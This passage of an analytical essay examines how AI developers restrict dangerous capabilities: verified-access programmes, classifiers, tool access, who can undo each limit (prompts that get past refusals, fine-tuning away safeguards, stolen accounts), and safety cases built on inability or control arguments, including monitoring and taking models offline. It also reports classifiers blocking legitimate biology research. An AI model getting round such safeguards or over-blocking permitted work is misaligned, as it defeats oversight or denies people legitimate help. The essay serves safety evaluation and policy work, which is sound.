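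Classifiers also make mistakes. Wybitul replies that a developer can ask for verification only where it would otherwise refuse, so that legitimate users gain an option without losing anything. This works if the check deters nearly all attackers. Blocking harmful requests that currently get through burdens legitimate users more, because the developer has to restrict answers that are now freely available. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. That figure comes from a keyword search of conversation topics among free and Pro users of Claude. It is an average over all of them, and the share could be close to 100% for a virologist.

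Experience with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suggests that such limits can obstruct legitimate work. When Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, it said that the safeguards would intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. It later rewrote the rules for biology and retrained the classifiers. Even then, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, the classifiers still blocked some low-risk questions, and the model was not yet usable for professional biology research. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* also acknowledges "high friction" for some researchers.

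Verification creates a privacy problem too, because it links a person's identity to what they ask. Wybitul recommends clear privacy policies and logging tools that protect users' privacy. Security teams may have to accept more monitoring in return for fewer refusals. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* requires most participants to let the company retain their data, although Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control.

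Some legitimate users will also fail the checks. Certificates that exist in one country may not exist in another, and Wybitul suggests approving such people by hand until there is a better arrangement. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists several reasons the company might turn an organisation away, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access, and having mainly military, intelligence or police customers. An organisation could therefore fail because of where it operates, even if it has done nothing wrong.

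The most difficult objection to restricting access is that someone Anthropic turns away can download an open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, instead. Developers mostly answer that restricted access buys time. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes giving defenders a "window of time" to fix flaws before similar models spread. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* offers them a "head start" for the same reason. This is a sound case for temporary restrictions, but their value depends on how long open models take to catch up and how quickly defenders use the time.

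### What verified users get

The three companies run access programmes for security work, and OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes one for the life sciences. The table lists the terms from the companies' own pages. A red team attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses.

| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals such as independent researchers | Malware analysis, incident response, checking reported flaws |
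| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Testing firms and in-house red teams, for up to 75 users | Authorised attacks and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals from some general models, for defensive work |
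| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals from newer general models; access to Cyber models |
| Google DeepMind, Fairwind | High-priority defenders, such as governments and healthcare providers | A specialised security model, including for threat simulation and reverse engineering |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations whose mission includes such research | General models for work such as vaccine development and genomics |

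OpenAI limits its more capable life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, to eligible institutions (*Request access*). In August 2026, Anthropic said it was setting up a biology programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants.

These programmes check what applicants can document. An in-house red team applying to Anthropic must show evidence of its organisation's security programme and of its own skills. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic can check at least some of this, but not what an applicant privately plans to do. It also bans "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level, but a careful attacker won't state that intent. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company's measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

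The programmes also make it hard to say what a named model will do. An approved organisation gets fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol with Daybreak Blue, but needs Daybreak Red for the same effect on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says approval changes nothing until someone also switches the access on. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a setting that programmers can change from one request to the next, so the same weights could refuse a request and then accept it when it is repeated.

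Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted for selected defenders. One product name can also cover two sets of weights. When Fable 5 launched, it passed certain risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lacked the reasoning ability to complete them. The Next Web reported that by August, Fable 5 was passing such requests to Opus 5 instead. This switch may have changed what users could get from Fable 5 even if its own weights stayed the same, so a tester would have to examine the substitute model as well.

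### The same weights with and without tools

Tools can give a model knowledge, computing power or a way to check its work. For example, search could supply facts that a filtered model like those of O'Brien and colleagues never learned.

Specialised software can do work that the model could not do alone. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes Claude designing small proteins that attach to a chosen target by running open-source programs for protein design and structure prediction, with a computing budget of up to $10,000 per target. Without those programs, Claude could presumably still explain the method, but it could not carry it out.

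Anthropic later had an internal model rewrite more than 30 such programs, which made them about four times faster on average. If the programs Claude used sped up by that much, the same budget would cover about four times as many runs. Faster tools can therefore let a model do more after its developer has finished testing it, without any change to its weights.

Running code lets a model check its work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each exploit a model drafts has a 5% chance of working. If the model can test 20 independent drafts against a copy of the target, the chance of finding at least one that works rises to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The user could run the drafts instead, so withholding code execution would slow a competent attacker down more than it would stop one.

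Even switching from one set of tools to another can change a test result, as it did for GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, so anyone making a claim about a model "with tools" should specify which ones.

### Who can undo each limit

A developer who says that a model doesn't use a tool may have withheld the tool or removed the model's skill at using it. To withhold a terminal, the developer changes a permission in the software around the model. Removing the skill requires changing the weights, for instance by unlearning, or training a new model without examples of commands and their results. Removing the skill would also make the model worse at ordinary programming.

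| Limit | Who can undo it while the weights are private | Who can undo it once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | The developer, or a user who finds a prompt that gets past it | Anyone who can fine-tune the model |
| Access for verified accounts only | The developer, or someone who takes over an approved account | Nobody needs to, because users need no account |
| Withholding a tool | Whoever runs the software that connects the model to the tool | Anyone who can connect the tool |
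| Removing skill at using a tool | The developer, or partly a user who explains the tool in the prompt | Anyone with suitable training data and enough computing power |

Even with a closed model, the developer may not control the tools. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to keep security work away from the open internet and to specify which systems the model may access. It also strongly encourages them to use a mode that reviews risky actions before the model takes them. Customers can adjust the review policy, so the protection depends partly on their choices.

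Anthropic keeps tighter control when a security firm uses the model on a client's behalf. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review its work. The client gets a finished report or corrected code and never prompts the model. The weights still hold the ability to write exploits, but the client can't use it directly.

### Promises about services and promises about weights

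The claim "the service will not do this for unverified users" is about a deployed system, so a tester would use an ordinary account with the safeguards on and try to get past both the refusals and the identity checks. "The model cannot do this" is a claim about the weights. To test it, the tester would switch the safeguards off, supply the tools an attacker might have and try fine-tuning.

The result for the service can also go out of date whenever the developer changes a classifier, a tool or the membership of a programme, so the claim needs a date. "Unverified accounts" would be more precise than "unverified users", because an approved person can lend out an account or have it stolen. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to use hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal but can't stop their owners from misusing them.

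## How the choice of unit changes a safety case

A developer usually promises that a model lacks a capability in order to support the conclusion that the model is safe enough to release. A safety case sets out the reasoning from the missing capability to that conclusion. The method comes from industries where a failure can kill people. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the UK formally introduced it for nuclear power in 1965, and engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of a system's development until they decommission it.

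### Claims, arguments and evidence

According to AISI, a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how this could work for cyberattacks. It starts with the broad claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, then breaks it into narrower claims until each is specific enough to test.

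Safety cases mostly use two kinds of argument. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for instance by listing the ways an attack could happen and arguing that the model makes none of them a serious concern. It works only if the list leaves out nothing important. Substitution replaces something the developer can't test with something similar that it can. For example, a developer might argue that a model is bad at finding flaws in real systems because it fails a set of exercises. This works only if the exercises are realistic. The safety case template also records "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. One is that testers may have a commercial incentive to choose tasks the model does badly.

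In the template, a threat consists of an attacker, a method and a target. The main example is a technical person without security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues advise testing the easiest threats first, since a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. This is reasonable for an ordinary model but riskier for a filtered one. A model that has lost its security knowledge might fail an easy task that depends on a well-known trick but still manage a harder one that mostly takes programming skill.

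### The argument from inability

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) compares a dangerous AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. An infant can't steal it, and neither can a robber in jail, but the robber could if released. In an inability argument, the system is like the infant because it couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with its weights public and every restriction removed. In a control argument, it is like the jailed robber because measures around it prevent the harm. The paper also describes arguments from trustworthiness, where the system could cause harm but reliably won't, and arguments from deference to credible AI advisers.

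For an inability argument, the developer has to show that:

1. A red team has found ways of causing the harm about as well as real attackers would.
2. A model that fails the red team's proxy tasks could not carry out any of those plans.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
5. The model will go on failing as people use and modify it.

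Clymer and colleagues class the removal of dangerous knowledge as a control measure, in which the developer keeps checking whether the system has relearned the facts and erases them again if it has. They rate this as weak to moderate evidence that needs support from other arguments, partly because many harmful strategies don't depend on particular facts. A developer can't repeat the erasure on weights that other people hold, so to rely on missing knowledge in that case, it has to show that the harm is impossible without that knowledge. This is an inability argument, which is much harder to make.

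*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, recommends judging open weights by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of them through fine-tuning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for tests of malicious fine-tuning, but adds that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously. Few developers have published such tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* identifies gpt-oss as the only known frontier open-weight model whose developer reported running them before release.

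Inability arguments also stop working once a model is capable enough, as *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws and develop exploits for them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore can't argue that Astra is unable to help attackers.

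OpenAI began to adopt safety cases at about the same time. Later that month, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and said it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and a required review before staff can use a research model, and again before public release. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) adds that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence falls short. It describes four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. All but the first depend on OpenAI keeping the weights private.

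### A case built on a missing domain

A hypothetical developer has filtered security literature out of a model's training data and wants to publish the weights. It worries that people with technical backgrounds but no security training might use the model to break into machines that still run a program with a published flaw. The developer could base its safety case on the claim that the model has no knowledge of computer security. The test figures in this example are invented.

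| Step | What the developer argues | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A non-expert uses the model to attack out-of-date machines | Other attackers or targets may matter more |
| Task | The attack takes security knowledge that the user doesn't have | The vendor's notice supplies the facts, and general programming skill does the rest |
| Proxy | 1,000 unpublished questions about attack methods and past flaws | The questions may miss what this attack requires |
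| Test result | 26% correct with four options per question | The model may know more than the questions bring out |
| After release | Relearning the subject takes a great deal of text | Someone may supply the text, or connect a search tool |

The test result is good evidence for the claim about knowledge, since 26% is about the score expected from guessing. The developer could strengthen this evidence with little extra work by adding a relearning test and questions that the model answers in its own words.

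The step from threat to task is much weaker, because the vendor's notice and the programming skills the model kept may be enough for the attack. The knowledge test can't detect this, since its questions cover only the material the developer removed.

To find out whether the model can carry out the attack without the missing knowledge, the developer would have to watch it try. The claim about the domain would then be only supporting evidence for a claim about a task. Alternatively, the developer could restrict the safety case to attacks that depend on the missing facts. Clymer and colleagues suggest that some attacks may be impossible without knowing certain facts about a server's operating system. But a model with a terminal could often look those up, so even this restricted case would need a condition about the model's tools.

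A filter can also leave too much knowledge in a model for a developer to claim that the domain is absent. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests of resistance to tampering, the larger of the two filtered gpt-oss models came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's leading closed model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology.

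### A case built on a budget

The same developer could instead make a claim about what people can do with the model:

> Nobody who spends up to $10,000 and 30 days can use this model to write a working exploit for a published flaw in common server software, unless they could have done so without it.

The last condition is necessary because some programmers can already write exploits on their own, which would otherwise make the claim false however weak the model was. Testing this condition requires a comparison group without the model, as in an uplift study.

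| Step | What the developer argues | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A non-expert has $10,000 and 30 days | Someone richer may do the hard part and share the result |
| Task | The attack takes a working exploit for a published flaw | The attacker may trick an employee into giving up a password instead |
| Proxy | 60 flaws picked at random, each on a sealed-off copy of the software | Real systems may differ from the copies |
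| Test result | No working exploits, with a debugger, web search and fine-tuning | Attackers may be better than the testers at getting results from the model |
| After release | The model will still fail with later tools | Better tools or cheaper computing may make the difference |

This case deals with recombination better. The testers give the model the vendor's notice and the tools, and count any working exploit, whatever the model had to combine to write it. If the model can rebuild what the filter removed, it has a chance to do so during the test.

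This makes the test much more expensive, and passing it would not fully prove the claim. If the 60 flaws are a random sample, a result of no exploits is compatible with a model that can exploit up to 4.9% of all such flaws. If 1,000 flaws appear in this software every year, the model could exploit as many as 49 of them. To bring the limit below 1%, the testers would need to try 299 flaws and see no exploits. If they spend the full $10,000 on each, the cost rises from $600,000 to almost $3 million.

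The testers also have to work as hard as the attackers covered by the claim would. Goemans and colleagues think limited effort may be enough when the attacker is unsophisticated. For more capable attackers, they recommend improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further work brings little gain. A government might still do better, because it could fine-tune the model on a private collection of flaws the testers have never seen. The developer could set a stricter threshold to allow for this, or exclude governments from the claim.

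The budget in the claim has to cover anyone who might modify the model and share it, not just the person who carries out the attack. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to the original developer's. Any of these groups could use a version that another has modified and republished. If a professional team spends $200,000 restoring the model's ability to write exploits and publishes the result, an ordinary user can download it for free.

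Many modifications cost far less than that, sometimes only tens of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a model's safeguards, but this provides little protection if they can download a version whose safeguards someone else has removed.

A dollar budget also buys more as computing gets cheaper and the software around models improves. Clymer and colleagues advise leaving a margin of safety, which a developer can measure with easier versions of the task. Somewhat better tools probably won't lead to a working exploit if the model can't trigger most of the flaws, but they might if it regularly reaches the last step. The developer of a closed model can use a smaller margin because it can withdraw the model, and Goemans and colleagues include an emergency procedure for doing so. They expect a safety case for an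 open model to need more foresight.

Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever the training data, later training, tools or form of release changes significantly. For open-weight models, these tests mainly help a developer decide whether to release its next version.

### What the narrower claim leaves out

Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in a safety case, which makes the difference between the two cases easier to see. Suppose the developer is 95% sure that the model lacks security knowledge but only 30% sure that the attack is impossible without it. The argument from the missing domain needs both claims, so it holds with probability 0.95 × 0.3, or about 29%.

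For the budget case, suppose the developer is 80% sure that the tests represent the attack well. If they do, the developer is 80% sure that the testers got as much out of the model as attackers could, and if that is also true, 85% sure that later tools won't change the result. The budget argument then holds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85, or about 54%. The claim about knowledge is far better supported than the claim about the budget, but it gives less reason to think that people are safe from the attack.

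The order could reverse for other threats. If a weapon depended on unpublished laboratory details, the developer might be 80% sure that nobody could make it without those details. The domain case would then have a 76% chance of holding, and it would require only a question set and some fine-tuning.

If the developer broadened the budget claim from exploits for published flaws to every serious computer attack, it would also need tests of whether the model can find unreported flaws, write malware and deceive employees. It would still have no tests for attacks that nobody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues deal with novel attacks separately, through monitoring after release and plans to revise the safety case and take the model offline. They admit that monitoring may not catch harm from open models in time, and a developer can't take an open model offline. A developer of open weights therefore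 has very little to support a broad claim where it covers novel attacks.

General weakness is one of the few kinds of evidence that cover harmful tasks nobody has listed. Clymer and colleagues give OpenAI's early model GPT-2 as an example of a system that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. GPT-2 is so limited that it would probably fail at unlisted harmful tasks too. A strong model from which a developer has removed one subject gives no such assurance, because any of its remaining abilities might be useful in an attack that the tests left out.

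A developer can argue that its model adds little to what attackers already have, instead of claiming that the model lacks a capability. Tse and colleagues accept such comparisons and recommend lighter checks for models well below the frontier. But they warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, even if each release looks acceptable compared with the one before.

### What the law asks developers to state

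California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. As TensorFeed summarises it, the law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk, but the law lets developers choose those thresholds.

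SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm a single incident could cause, with thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incidents it covers include expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. These are closer to tasks than to domains of knowledge. An attack that a person directs using an exploit from the model might not count, even though this is the kind of attack the hypothetical developer is worried about.

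The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announced that it had removed a capability that could contribute to a catastrophe, but had only filtered some documents, it might have to defend that wording.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Neither requirement includes a rule for dividing what a model can do into separate capabilities.

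The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show they comply with the EU AI Act, is more detailed. Developers who follow it are expected to define measurable levels of risk in terms of model capabilities, and to try to bring out those capabilities about as well as realistic attackers could, but they still choose the capabilities. OpenAI's framework for the California and EU rules covers areas including cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (OpenAI, 2026). Each area is broad enough to contain many domains, skills and tasks.

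The EU rules do address changes after release. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes a duty to revise a model's report if later training changes the model's capabilities or new connections to other software raise the risk. Tse and colleagues add that someone who modifies an open model can become its legal "provider" if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A company that restored a removed capability might therefore take on a provider's duties, but an anonymous attacker would be unlikely to comply with them.

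None of these rules specifies a unit. One developer could report on "cyber" by testing what its model knows about security, and another by testing whether novices can break into a server with its model's help. Readers couldn't use the two reports to tell which model was more dangerous.
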